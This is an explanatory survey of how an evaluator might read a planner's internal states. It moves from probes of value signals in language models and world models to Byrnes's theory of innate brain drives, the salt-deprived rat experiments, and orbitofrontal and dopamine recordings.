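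The list doesn't contain everything that the model uses, however. When the model had to continue a story set in the past, it correctly predicted text in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words. The word did appear when the model had to answer a question about when the events happened. Similarly, a property could shape a plan without appearing in the list that an evaluator reads. The list also contains only single words or word fragments, which makes longer concepts harder to identify.

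### Value signals in a language model's hidden states

A planner's latent states may also contain estimates of how well things are going. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates with a small probe V, which reads a model's activations at one layer while it solves a problem. The reward r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training reduces the squares of these errors:

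- δ = γV(next state) − V(present state), at every step before the last
- δ = r − V(last state), at the last step

Each estimate moves towards the next one, and the last moves towards the actual reward. The researchers then tested the probe before the model had written any of its answer. The probe's predictions of success hardly changed when they removed more than 99% of its inputs, leaving a few "value neurons". The value neurons for two of the datasets overlapped by more than 60%.

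Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut the model's accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across four layers. Doing the same to random neurons left it at 74.6%. This shows that the model depends on the value neurons to do maths, but not that it uses them to estimate its chance of success. Neurons that many calculations depend on might also help predict success, and random neurons are a poor control for that. The value here is also only the chance of matching an answer key, which may be irrelevant to an evaluator with another goal.

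Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", whose activity rises when a result is better than the probe predicted and falls when it is worse. They are named after brain cells that signal reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward previously expected and the reward received or now expected. Xu and colleagues support the comparison with case studies.

*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) trains a separate reward model on activations after a sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a small number of active features. The training labels record only whether the final answer was right, but the reward model scores every step. Correct reasoning generally scored higher than incorrect reasoning. This result again measures decoding accuracy, and an average difference doesn't show that an individual high score is reliable.

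### Scoring reasoning that has no words

Some language models now carry out part of their reasoning in vectors instead of written steps. Reward models built for text can't score these "latent thoughts". *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore adds a scoring head g to the reasoning model:

r = g(x, h₁, …, hₜ)

Here x is the prompt, h₁ to hₜ are the thoughts so far, and r estimates how promising it is to continue. Training the head on each candidate separately worked poorly because the head had to learn which of several thoughts at the same step were better.

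*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) studied COCONUT, a method that feeds a model's hidden states back to it as thoughts. It found that vectors from correct and incorrect reasoning had almost the same geometric structure, so a reward model had little to separate them by. The paper concludes that the reasoning model itself needs training that makes the two kinds of thought more distinct, which would mean that improving the evaluator alone isn't enough.

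One can also judge a thought by the answers it leads to. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) holds a thought fixed, samples several answers and averages their rewards. If three of four answers are correct, the thought scores 0.75. This gives a useful training signal without anyone having to interpret the thought vector, but it only works for questions whose answers someone can check.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) moves the evaluator's own reasoning into vectors. Its judge compares two responses without writing out its reasons, which saves considerable time, and predicts preferences with competitive accuracy. A separate interpreter reconstructs the reasons afterwards. The evidence that these reconstructions are accurate comes from vectors derived from a teacher's reasoning, so it is weaker support for reconstructions of the judge's reasoning. People using such an evaluator would need to trust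 one system to read the planner's states and another to read the evaluator's.

### Reading a world model

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and a robot's world model may be harder to read because its states have no built-in link to words. LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the encoding of the next observation instead of the observation itself.

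The rotated cup showed that good prediction doesn't determine the code. However, *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) cites a result that, under one set of statistical assumptions, a JEPA recovers the variables that drive events up to a rotation or reflection. A rotation can mix the variables, so each stored number could depend on both of the cup's coordinates. The paper's own theorem gives conditions under which the variables stay separate and only their order and individual scales can change, as in the quarter-turned code (−y, x). An evaluator would then still have to find out which number holds x and how to convert it, but it wouldn't have to separate x from y.

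Engineers can also train a model so that its states are easier to read. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) trains a model so that a robot's joint positions can be predicted from each latent state, and the change in joint angles from each pair of states. These objectives apply only in training, so planning takes no more computation than before. The model did better than earlier latent world models when the researchers probed its states, planned with them and used them to train policies, including on a real robot. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) aligns successive latent states with measured physical states. On four planning tasks, its model succeeded more often than one trained only to infer the action between successive states.

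Both methods need measurements of whatever they make readable. Robots already measure their joint angles, but an ordinary robot has no sensor for a crack in a cup or an injury to a person. Even if an evaluator can read encoded states, it may not be able to read imagined ones, as Vakalis's test with the simulated cheetah showed.

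## How could innate drives in the brain judge learned concepts?

People have no sense organ for debt or friendship, just as an ordinary robot has no sensor for an injured person. People still care about debt and friendship, so the brain must have some way of attaching motives to concepts that form only after birth. Steven Byrnes, who objected that LeCun's fixed cost had no way to refer to such concepts, proposes that some brain circuits learn to forecast a limited set of bodily signals, such as a salty taste or goosebumps, from whatever the animal is thinking. Innate circuits then judge these forecasts without having to read the concepts themselves.

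### What the genome can wire in advance

Byrnes sets out the problem in *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (revised January 2026). He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of its circuits.

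A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird diving at it. The genome can produce this reaction because it builds the detector, in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus, and connects it to the circuits for running. The visual cortex may learn to recognise the same shape, but which neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so the genome can't wire them to the running circuits in advance. Byrnes thinks this is why animals process sight, taste and smell twice, once in each subsystem.

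Debt and popularity are harder cases, because the brainstem has no detector for either. This is the ontology identification problem again, except that the genome, rather than a programmer, specifies the evaluator. The evaluator has to use a small set of concepts that evolved long ago to judge concepts that the planner learns during a single animal's life.

The problem is only this severe if the cortex learns from scratch, which researchers dispute. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that many computational neuroscientists agree with him and most evolutionary psychologists disagree. His opponents think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If one of those modules represented friends, the genome could connect a motive to it directly. Debt would still need another explanation, because it is too recent for evolution to have built a module for it.

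### Forecasts as a common vocabulary

Let z be the activity across the cortex while an animal perceives, remembers or imagines something. Byrnes calls this a thought, and it corresponds to a latent state in an artificial agent. Many small circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, receive z as input. Each assessor i produces a forecast of one innate signal:

pᵢ = gᵢ(z)

Each assessor makes a forecast pᵢ of one signal, such as salivation, crying or a racing heart. A moment later, the hypothalamus or brainstem either produces the real signal sᵢ or doesn't, and the difference between sᵢ and pᵢ corrects the assessor. This correction strengthens connections from cortical neurons that helped the forecast and weakens the others. In Byrnes's example of kittens shivering in cold rain, the cortical pattern for the scene forms because it helps a person understand what they see. If the scene has often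 come before tears, the crying assessor also comes to rely on the pattern, and the person can then bring on tears by imagining the kittens.

One assessor forecasts valence, the brain's overall estimate of how good the present thought is, and it corresponds to the critic in an artificial agent. The innate circuits compute the actual valence v from all the forecasts and from their own measurements b of the body, such as pain or the sodium level:

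v = S(p₁, …, pₙ, b)

The innate drives can accept the critic's forecast or override it. A thought with high valence persists and can lead to action, while one with low valence gives way to another thought. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work.

| Thought | Body | Forecast of salty taste | Forecast of nausea | Critic's forecast | Resulting valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
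| Approach very salty water | Enough sodium | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 (critic accepted) |
| Approach very salty water | Short of sodium | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | +0.8 (critic overridden) |
| Bite into a fruit that came before sickness | Either | 0 | 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.7 (critic overridden) |
| Walk home | Either | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 (critic accepted) |

The first two rows have identical forecasts. The valence differs because the innate rule S also depends on the sodium level.

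Together, the functions gᵢ translate cortical activity into the few quantities that the innate circuits can use. Nobody has to match concepts one by one, because each assessor learns from any cortical pattern that helps it forecast its signal. Singh's probe learned to read position from a world model's latent states in much the same way, but it learned from a fixed set of labels. The innate circuits supply new labels throughout life, so the assessors should be able to adjust when the cortex reorganises its concepts. However, the forecasts carry limited information, and the innate circuits must treat two thoughts alike if they produce the same forecasts.

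All of this is theory, including the anatomy. Byrnes places the assessors mostly in the striatum and closely related regions. He estimates that the critic takes up perhaps 20% of this tissue in rodents, and each of several hundred other assessors far less than 1%.

### The lever that predicted salt

The theory implies that a change in the body can reverse an animal's response to a learned cue without any new learning. Robinson and Berridge observed such a reversal in 12 rats that had never been seriously short of salt (*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, 2013). When a metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing, and both liquids were delivered regardless of what the rat did.

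After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe sodium shortage, and the next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although they had never tasted the strong salt solution while short of sodium. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so general excitement can't explain the result.

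Before any salt arrived, more than 80% of the rats also began to make the tongue and paw movements that rats normally make when they taste something pleasant. When the researchers later delivered the solution, the rats made 40 times more of these movements than on any earlier day. After five days of free access to salt, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution again.

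The rats must have stored something more specific than "this lever is bad", because a sodium shortage would be irrelevant to that memory. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the lever triggered the same forecast of salt before and after the injection, but the innate circuits responded to it differently, as in the first two rows of the table. In a comment on his earlier essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), he also suggests that a rat would nibble the lever, even though the metal isn't salty, because high valence strengthens whatever thought the rat is having, and at that moment the rat is attending to the lever.

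Byrnes accepts that the rats might have learned that salt is good during a shortage. They may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their feed probably tasted slightly salty. The critic could then have learned the rule from these experiences and generalised it to a much stronger salt solution. He thinks this is less likely but worth testing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection to the 2020 essay, which had described the genome as installing a goal in the rat's brain. He pointed out that natural selection favoured reproductive success, but rats have no concept of that and instead have complicated machinery that helped earlier rats reproduce. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the genome to a programmer who writes the innate part of a learning agent, not evolution to a training process. Yudkowsky's point still matters for any evaluator of this kind, because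 the innate rules can be bad even when the forecasts are accurate.

### Other explanations of the reversal

The result rules out one simple explanation, that the rat stores only a value for each cue. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train a critic, adjusts a cue's value a little after each outcome. After 50 disgusting outcomes, the salt lever's value would be negative, and it could rise only after the rat tasted the salt again and liked it.

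Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats used a model of what the lever predicts. The lever brings the specific taste to mind, and the body's current state determines what that taste is worth. But Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that the rats remembered strong salt only as unpleasant, so a search through remembered outcomes would have found nothing good about it. The positive value must have had another source.

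Robinson and Berridge use a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If we ignore later rewards, it gives the cue a motivational value of

r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ represents the current state of the body and of the brain's motivation circuits. When κ is 1, the learned value stays the same. If r is −2, any κ above about 7.4 makes the total positive. But adding the same amount to every cue would also have made the third lever attractive, and the rats went on ignoring it. So κ has to apply only to cues for salt, and the formula doesn't include a way to identify them. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to a sensory memory of saltiness. The more general idea, that a cue and a bodily state produce motivation together, comes from the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion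 and Motivation* recounts.

*Reward Bases* (2024) presents a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's present needs. Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt, and salt has a weight of −2 normally and +2 during a shortage. When a shortage begins, the lever's value changes from −2 to +2 without any learning, while a lever that predicts no salt is unaffected. The calculation is close to Byrnes's account, because both combine a stable forecast with a weight that depends on the body's state. But the separate values in *Reward Bases* are long-term estimates, like those of a critic, whereas Byrnes thinks most bodily forecasts reach only a few seconds ahead.

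Dayan and Berridge call the rats' behaviour "model-based". Byrnes objects because the term covers both the world model that the cortex learns and the fixed rule that salt is good during a shortage. The dispute is partly about words, but the substantive question is whether the positive value comes from an innate rule in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The salt experiment alone can't answer that, because every account except the stored-value one predicts the same behaviour.

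### When rats have to taste first

Other experiments seem to contradict the salt result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with both devices disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

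Byrnes attributes the difference to timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived when it retracted. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and push open a flap. Byrnes thinks that forecasts of bodily signals fade quickly over such delays, while the critic's forecasts extend much further ahead. At the lever, the innate circuits would have received no forecast of a drink, so the rat's behaviour depended on the critic, which had learned nothing about sugar water and thirst.

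Balleine had already found a similar contrast within a single task in 1992. Rats that had learned to work for food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap, the last step before eating. They cut back on lever pressing only after eating the food while full, but opened the flap less even without that experience. The smell of food behind the flap might have caused this difference, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that the experience mattered more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones.

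A third experiment shows how easily one can misread such behaviour. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues gave rats salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. The second group had the reverse arrangement. When the researchers made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often, although pressing it had opened the door to salt water for only one group. Rats that had received more salt water in training pressed more. Byrnes suggests that the cage triggered a weak forecast of salt, which made the rats eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to try. An observer who saw only the first group would have concluded that the rats were pressing the lever to get salt.

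These results fit short-range forecasts better than separate long-term values. If the rats had already learned a long-term value for water from the lever, thirst should have increased that value's weight immediately. *Reward Bases* could still explain the result if the rats didn't treat concentrated sugar water as a kind of water. This explanation has some support, because rats given more dilute sugar water changed their behaviour without the extra experience.

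Byrnes has also weakened his claim about timing. In his original example, Dickinson ate watermelon on holiday, drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. But in January 2026 Byrnes added that, after gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would probably have felt sick just thinking about it. So some bodily forecasts seem to reach further ahead, at least in people. A planner that considers outcomes weeks away would still have to rely mostly on the critic, whose forecasts can go out of date when the body's needs change.

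### Which parts have direct neural evidence

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone presents Byrnes's theory and collects evidence for it in a 2026 article in Asterisk. He had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. The table combines his evidence with recordings made during salt experiments and shows what each finding does not establish.

| Part of the account | Direct neural evidence | Still theory |
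|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits drive social behaviour | Specific circuits in the mouse hypothalamus take part in loneliness and mating | Similar circuits underlie human shame or a sense of justice |
| The brain has many separate teaching signals | Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre | Hundreds of assessors in mammals each forecast a different innate signal |
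| The body's state changes the brain's response to a learned cue | Neurons in the rat's ventral pallidum fire more when a salt cue and a sodium shortage occur together | An innate rule applied to a forecast of salt causes the change |
| A learned standard can produce a reward signal | Dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches the tutor's song | The same arrangement works for abstract concepts |

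In the ventral pallidum recordings that Dayan and Berridge describe, the cue was a diffuse sound that the rats couldn't approach, so the neurons weren't just responding to the rats' movements towards it. Robinson and Berridge found a similar pattern in separate rats by measuring Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Fos in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, rose most when the lever and the sodium shortage occurred together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine activity normally falls below baseline in response to the taste of salt, but peaks after sodium depletion. These measurements show where and when activity changes, but none of them isolates an assessor, shows that it forecasts a particular innate signal, and tests whether changing the forecast changes the animal's motives.

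Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put many specific rules there and a more uniform learning system in the cortex. But the variety of cell types is only indirect evidence about what the cells compute.

### Social motives without an obvious sensor

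A signal from the tongue soon shows whether a forecast of salt was correct, but it is much less clear what signal could do this for shame. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The brainstem has no representation of scientists or professional respect, so Byrnes's theory needs some innate signal from which an assessor could have learned that this situation should trigger shame.

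Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus produce it when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason for alarm, as in tickling or a play fight. Marblestone says researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A laughter assessor could first learn to predict laughter from the sight of an approaching hand, and later from a teasing remark or an awkward silence. The innate rule would stay the same while the concepts that trigger it became more abstract.

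Computer models show that simple innate cues can support this kind of learning. In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues described a system that starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. It labels the likely cause as a hand, then learns the direction of a person's gaze on the assumption that people usually look at their hands. Gaze direction could help an infant learn what other people are attending to.

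There is also some evidence that what people learn through language can change their bodily responses. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (2026), startle and skin responses rose as soon as researchers told people that a strong shock would return, or reattached the electrode, before any new shock. In two of the experiments, responses also rose to a cue that had signalled safety, so part of the effect was general alarm. The study fits the idea that bodily forecasts depend on what a person believes, but the participants had already felt the shock.

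Friendship is harder to explain. If innate circuits produce pleasure in response to a smile and a warm touch, assessors could learn to forecast this pleasure from a particular person's face, then from their voice on the telephone, and eventually from a letter. That would explain why people seek their friends' company, but not why they want their friends to be happy even when they won't see it. An assessor trained only on smiles would give the same forecast for a friend and a flatterer who smiles as warmly, just as de Blanc's map gave the painted wall the same utility as the real one. To explain concern for the friend, the theory needs an innate signal that depends on what a person believes about someone else's feelings. Marblestone writes that Byrnes's hypotheses about specific social instincts are not yet fully worked out, either biologically or as algorithms, and expects testing them to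 require large brain-mapping projects.

Byrnes nevertheless argues in his revised series that friendship and justice ultimately come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that MuZero would never begin to fight for justice if its reward were always zero. This supports the need for some reward, but a general reward for approval might be enough, without a specific drive for justice. He also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour. This is stronger evidence, though extending it to human ideals is still an inference. He also argues on philosophical grounds that a cortex that only learns to predict its inputs would acquire facts, and that facts alone don't determine what anyone ought to want.

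### Values learned from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and AI, gives culture a much larger role. He proposes that adult human values are mainly concepts in the latent space of a world model that people learn largely through language. Conversation, reading and personal history determine which concepts lie close together. Some concepts, such as loyalty or fairness, acquire positive or negative associations, partly from innate rewards and partly because people imitate what others approve of. The prefrontal cortex then uses these concepts to guide planning, much as a prompt guides a language model.

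Millidge thinks this explains why people's values contradict one another, vary with the situation and can change after a conversation or a book. He also argues that innate rewards give little guidance once people have enough food and shelter, which leaves room for other influences. But the innate drives in Byrnes's account include companionship and status, which food and shelter don't satisfy.

Byrnes's and Millidge's accounts both include a learned world model and innate rewards, and Millidge credits Byrnes with many of his ideas. They disagree about whether a learned value can come to guide behaviour independently of the innate drives. For example, someone might read a book about factory farming and stop eating meat. For Byrnes, the book changes what the person expects, and the new thoughts produce different forecasts, perhaps of disgust or of another creature's distress, but the innate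 circuits still supply the motive. For Millidge, the book can change the person's behaviour without new support from an innate drive, by connecting meat to concepts such as cruelty that already guide the person's plans. Millidge describes his account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, and no neural recording yet distinguishes between the two accounts.

Byrnes's view is supported by his description of high-functioning sociopaths, who understand language and the social world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If culture and language were enough to produce concern for others, these people should acquire it as everyone else does. But Byrnes relies partly on his own acquaintance with a few such people, and someone can know a culture's moral concepts without having formed the associations that Millidge's theory requires.

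## Do prediction and valuation share representations in the cortex?

Byrnes and Millidge both assume that the brain uses what the cortex has learned about the world to value things. Neuroscientists have tested parts of this assumption by recording from the cortex, damaging it, and measuring the effect on value signals. Many of these experiments concern the orbitofrontal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes.

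"Shared" can mean three things here. In the weakest sense, prediction and valuation share a region, so a scanner detects both signals in the same place. In a stronger sense, they share neurons, so a single cell's firing depends both on what is about to happen and on how good it is. In the strongest sense, they share a population code, meaning that the brain uses the same pattern of activity across many neurons to predict events and to value them. Only a shared population code would mean that the brain's evaluator reads the same latent states as its planner.

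The same neurons can represent prediction and value without using the same code for both. Suppose one neuron's firing rate, measured relative to its resting rate, is p + v and another's is p − v, where p stands for a predicted event and v for its value. Both rates depend on both quantities, but half their sum is p and half their difference is v. A circuit that computes half the difference therefore recovers the value, and its output doesn't change when p changes.

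### A store of values or a map of tasks

*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes two main theories of the orbitofrontal cortex. According to value theory, the region represents how much each option is worth. For example, some of its neurons respond to an odour that predicts a particular juice, and the response weakens after the animal has drunk its fill of it. Electrically stimulating the region also shifts monkeys' choices.

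According to task-state theory, the region represents where the animal stands in a task, including facts it can't currently see. Value can be part of such a state, so the theories overlap. Reversal learning shows what a task state adds. Suppose object A earns a reward and object B doesn't, and then the experimenter swaps them. An animal that stores only a value for each object has to relearn both. If every trial moves each value a fifth of the way towards the new result, A falls from 1 to 0.41 and B rises from 0 to 0.59 over four trials, and B doesn't overtake A until the fourth. An animal that represents "A is rewarded" and "B is rewarded" as two states can switch as soon as it infers that the state has changed.

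Both theories have difficulty explaining the effects of orbitofrontal damage. Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions can learn as well as healthy monkeys which new objects bring rewards, which is surprising if the region stores values. In another task, monkeys had to choose items from one group four times in a row and then an item from a second group, with no cue showing which rule currently applied. Monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones, even though the task required tracking a hidden state.

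It is now doubtful whether reversal learning depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Early lesion studies found that damage there impaired it, which task-state theory can explain, but Barack also cites more recent lesions that had no such effect. Differences in lesion method may explain the conflicting results. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* that some lesions also destroy nerve fibres connecting other regions. An animal with such a lesion may fail because it lost those connections, not because it lost orbitofrontal neurons.

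### Hidden states in the scanner

Schuck, Cai and colleagues tested task-state theory directly in 27 people (*Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, 2016). Each picture showed an overlapping face and house, and participants judged whether one of them was young or old. They kept judging the same category until its age changed, then switched to the other category on the next trial.

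To follow these rules, a participant needed four binary facts: the current age, the category to judge, the previous trial's age, and the category judged on that trial. These combine into 16 states. A participant who knew which category to judge could see the current age on the screen, but had to remember or infer the other three facts. Participants made errors on only 2.3% of trials.

The researchers trained a classifier to identify the state from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. It was right 12.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. All three hidden facts contributed to its accuracy, but the visible age did not. When the researchers replaced the facts about the previous trial with facts about the trial before that, which no longer mattered, accuracy fell to 8.1% and the classifier detected nothing about the irrelevant trial. Orbitofrontal activity therefore seems to represent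 information that the task requires but that isn't visible.

An accuracy of 12.2% is far from a full readout of the state, but people whose states were easier to decode made fewer errors (the correlation between decoding accuracy and error rate was −0.58). Decoding accuracy averaged 11% over the five trials before an error and fell to 4.2% on the error trial. In a search of the whole brain, all three hidden facts could be decoded only from the medial orbitofrontal cortex, though the researchers didn't correct the statistical threshold in that comparison for the number of places they searched.

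Schuck and colleagues didn't vary reward from state to state, so their task couldn't show whether the brain uses this code to compute value. Vaidya, Jones and colleagues varied both state and reward in *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (2021). Their participants sold photographs in three imaginary goblin kingdoms that liked different things. Each of nine background scenes belonged to a kingdom, but participants had to work out which scenes went together from what sold in each. They then learned the prices of new kinds of photograph in one scene per kingdom, and had to apply them in the other six scenes without feedback. The people chosen for scanning were right 96% of the time on their first attempts, so they must have inferred the values.

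The researchers then compared activity patterns. If two scenes from the same kingdom produce similar patterns in a region, the region probably represents the kingdom. They found this mainly in the lateral prefrontal cortex and in parietal areas. The orbitofrontal cortex clearly represented expected value, but they found no sign of the kingdoms when they tested the region as a whole. In a finer search, they found some sign of them in its central part, which is weak evidence for state coding there.

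The two tasks made different demands, which may explain the disagreement. Schuck's participants had to update their hidden state from memory on almost every trial, whereas Vaidya's always had the scene in front of them. Vaidya and colleagues also scanned only people who did well in a first session, about half the total, and only after they had worked out the kingdoms. They suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to build a task map or resolve doubt about the current state, while the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas use the map to control behaviour. Whatever the explanation, value and state coding don't always appear most strongly in the same region.

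### What dopamine neurons lose after a lesion

Lesions can show whether one brain signal depends on another, which brain scans can't. In 2011, Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory destroyed part of the orbitofrontal cortex on one side of the brain in seven rats and recorded from dopamine neurons on the same side. These neurons normally signal reward prediction errors, so changes in their firing reveal what reward the brain expected. The other side of the brain was intact, and the rats behaved almost normally.

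Each rat smelled one of three odours, which signalled whether to go to the left well, go to the right well, or choose freely. The wells supplied sugar water, and the experimenters sometimes changed how much a well gave or how long the rat had to wait. In healthy rats, dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and less when an expected one did not, and both effects faded as the rats learned. In the lesioned rats, the response to an unexpected reward was weaker and hardly faded, and no neuron fired significantly less when a reward was missing.

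After the lesion, the neurons still fired more for an odour that signalled the better reward, though the difference was smaller than usual. The researchers had expected the lesion to remove information about value. The clearest loss was on free-choice trials, where the same odour came before both choices and so didn't indicate which one the rat would make. In healthy rats, firing already differed according to which well the rat was about to enter, but in lesioned rats it did not.

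A simplified calculation, not the laboratory's own model, shows how failing to distinguish two states could keep error signals from shrinking with practice. Suppose the left well gives two drops, the right well gives one, and the rat visits them equally often. If the brain represents the wells as separate states, it learns to expect two drops on the left and one on the right, and the errors fall to zero. If it merges them into one state, it learns to expect 1.5 drops at either well, and the errors stay at +0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right however long the rat practises.

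| | Left well | Right well |
|---|---|---|
| Drops before the swap | 2 | 1 |
| Drops after the swap | 1 | 2 |
| Error just after the swap, separate states | −1 | +1 |
| Error after more learning, separate states | 0 | 0 |
| Error just after the swap, merged state | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Error after more learning, merged state | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With the merged state, the response to a better reward is weaker and doesn't fade, as in the recordings. The merged state also predicts a small, permanent dip at the poorer well, which the recordings didn't show. Using a fuller model, the laboratory concluded that the lesion had blurred the task states the brain uses to compute value. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors* fits this view, with the cortex supplying predictions and other areas comparing them with what happens.

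Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, repeated the experiment with nine rats that had damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, and five healthy rats. In the rats with damage, dopamine neurons did not signal unexpected or missing rewards, but they responded normally to the odours.

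A model that blurred the two wells together, as in the explanation for orbitofrontal damage, did not fit this result. It lost its normal responses to odours and predicted a large error the first time a well gave a second drop, but the lesioned rats' neurons showed no such error response. The researchers then built a second model with separate states for each block of trials, since experienced rats might recognise the usual reward arrangements. They blurred the transitions between these blocks. In this model, a surprising reward is evidence that the block has changed, so it leads to a revised estimate of the state instead of a large error, which is similar to how the neurons seemed to respond.

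On this reading, the orbitofrontal cortex keeps track of where the rat is within a trial, and the hippocampus keeps track of which block it is in. Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in the journal version. The lesions show that normal error signals depend on both regions, but the claim that the regions supply states, rather than something else, depends on the models. The hippocampal model extends the orbitofrontal one, and the researchers devised its second version after the first had failed, so the second version's good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

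### Beliefs about whether a reward will come

Dopamine neurons also respond as if the brain calculates the probability of a hidden state. In 2017, Clara Starkweather and colleagues gave mice an odour followed by a reward after a delay of 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The reward always came in one version of the task, but in the other it was omitted on one trial in ten, and the mouse had no cue to which kind of trial it was in.

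When the reward is certain, a longer wait means that it must be about to arrive, so a late reward should be less surprising than an early one. When the reward is uncertain, a long wait also suggests that none is coming. Suppose half of the possible arrival times have passed without a reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trial is a rewarded one has fallen from 0.9 to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

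In the uncertain version, once 90% of the possible arrival times have passed, the probability that a reward is still coming is down to 0.47, so a reward at that point should be a considerable surprise. As expected, dopamine responses became smaller for later rewards in the certain version and larger in the uncertain one.

These results show that the value signal reflects an inference about a hidden state, but not where the brain makes the inference. A year later the same group silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies close to the orbitofrontal cortex. This changed the dopamine responses only when the reward was uncertain, which is causal evidence that part of the cortex contributes to valuation when the animal has to infer the state.

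Jay Hennig and colleagues showed in 2023 that the brain need not build a predictive model of the task first and then compute value from it. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, on tasks of this kind. The networks received only the observations, and were trained only to estimate future reward, not to infer hidden states. Their errors nevertheless resembled the dopamine responses, and their internal activity came to encode the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, provided the networks were large enough.

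A belief-like code in a value system therefore does not prove that the system shares a code with a general predictor. The value system might have developed the code on its own, because estimating reward in such tasks requires it. Such a code would only need to keep the distinctions that affect reward, like the value-equivalent models described earlier. To show that valuation uses a broader model of the world, an experiment would have to test whether the value system uses facts that the animal learned before they affected reward.

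### Shared neurons with separate codes

Single-cell recordings show more detail than brain scans. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) offered two monkeys zero to eight drops of juice for holding their gaze on a point for several seconds. The monkeys could refuse by looking away, even halfway through. The team recorded 410 orbitofrontal units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons whose signals the researchers couldn't separate.

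Most units didn't specialise, and the same unit often responded to the size of the offer, whether the monkey accepted it, and the reward it could now expect. For each variable, Kimmel and colleagues calculated how strongly every unit responded and used the results as weights. Adding up the units' activity with one set of weights gave a signal for the size of the offer, and other sets gave signals for the choice and the expected reward. The sets of weights differed enough for another brain area to read each variable separately, as with the sum and difference of the two imaginary neurons. The offer-size signal had disappeared by about a second and a half after the offer, while the monkey still had seconds to wait, so the other area would have to read it before then.

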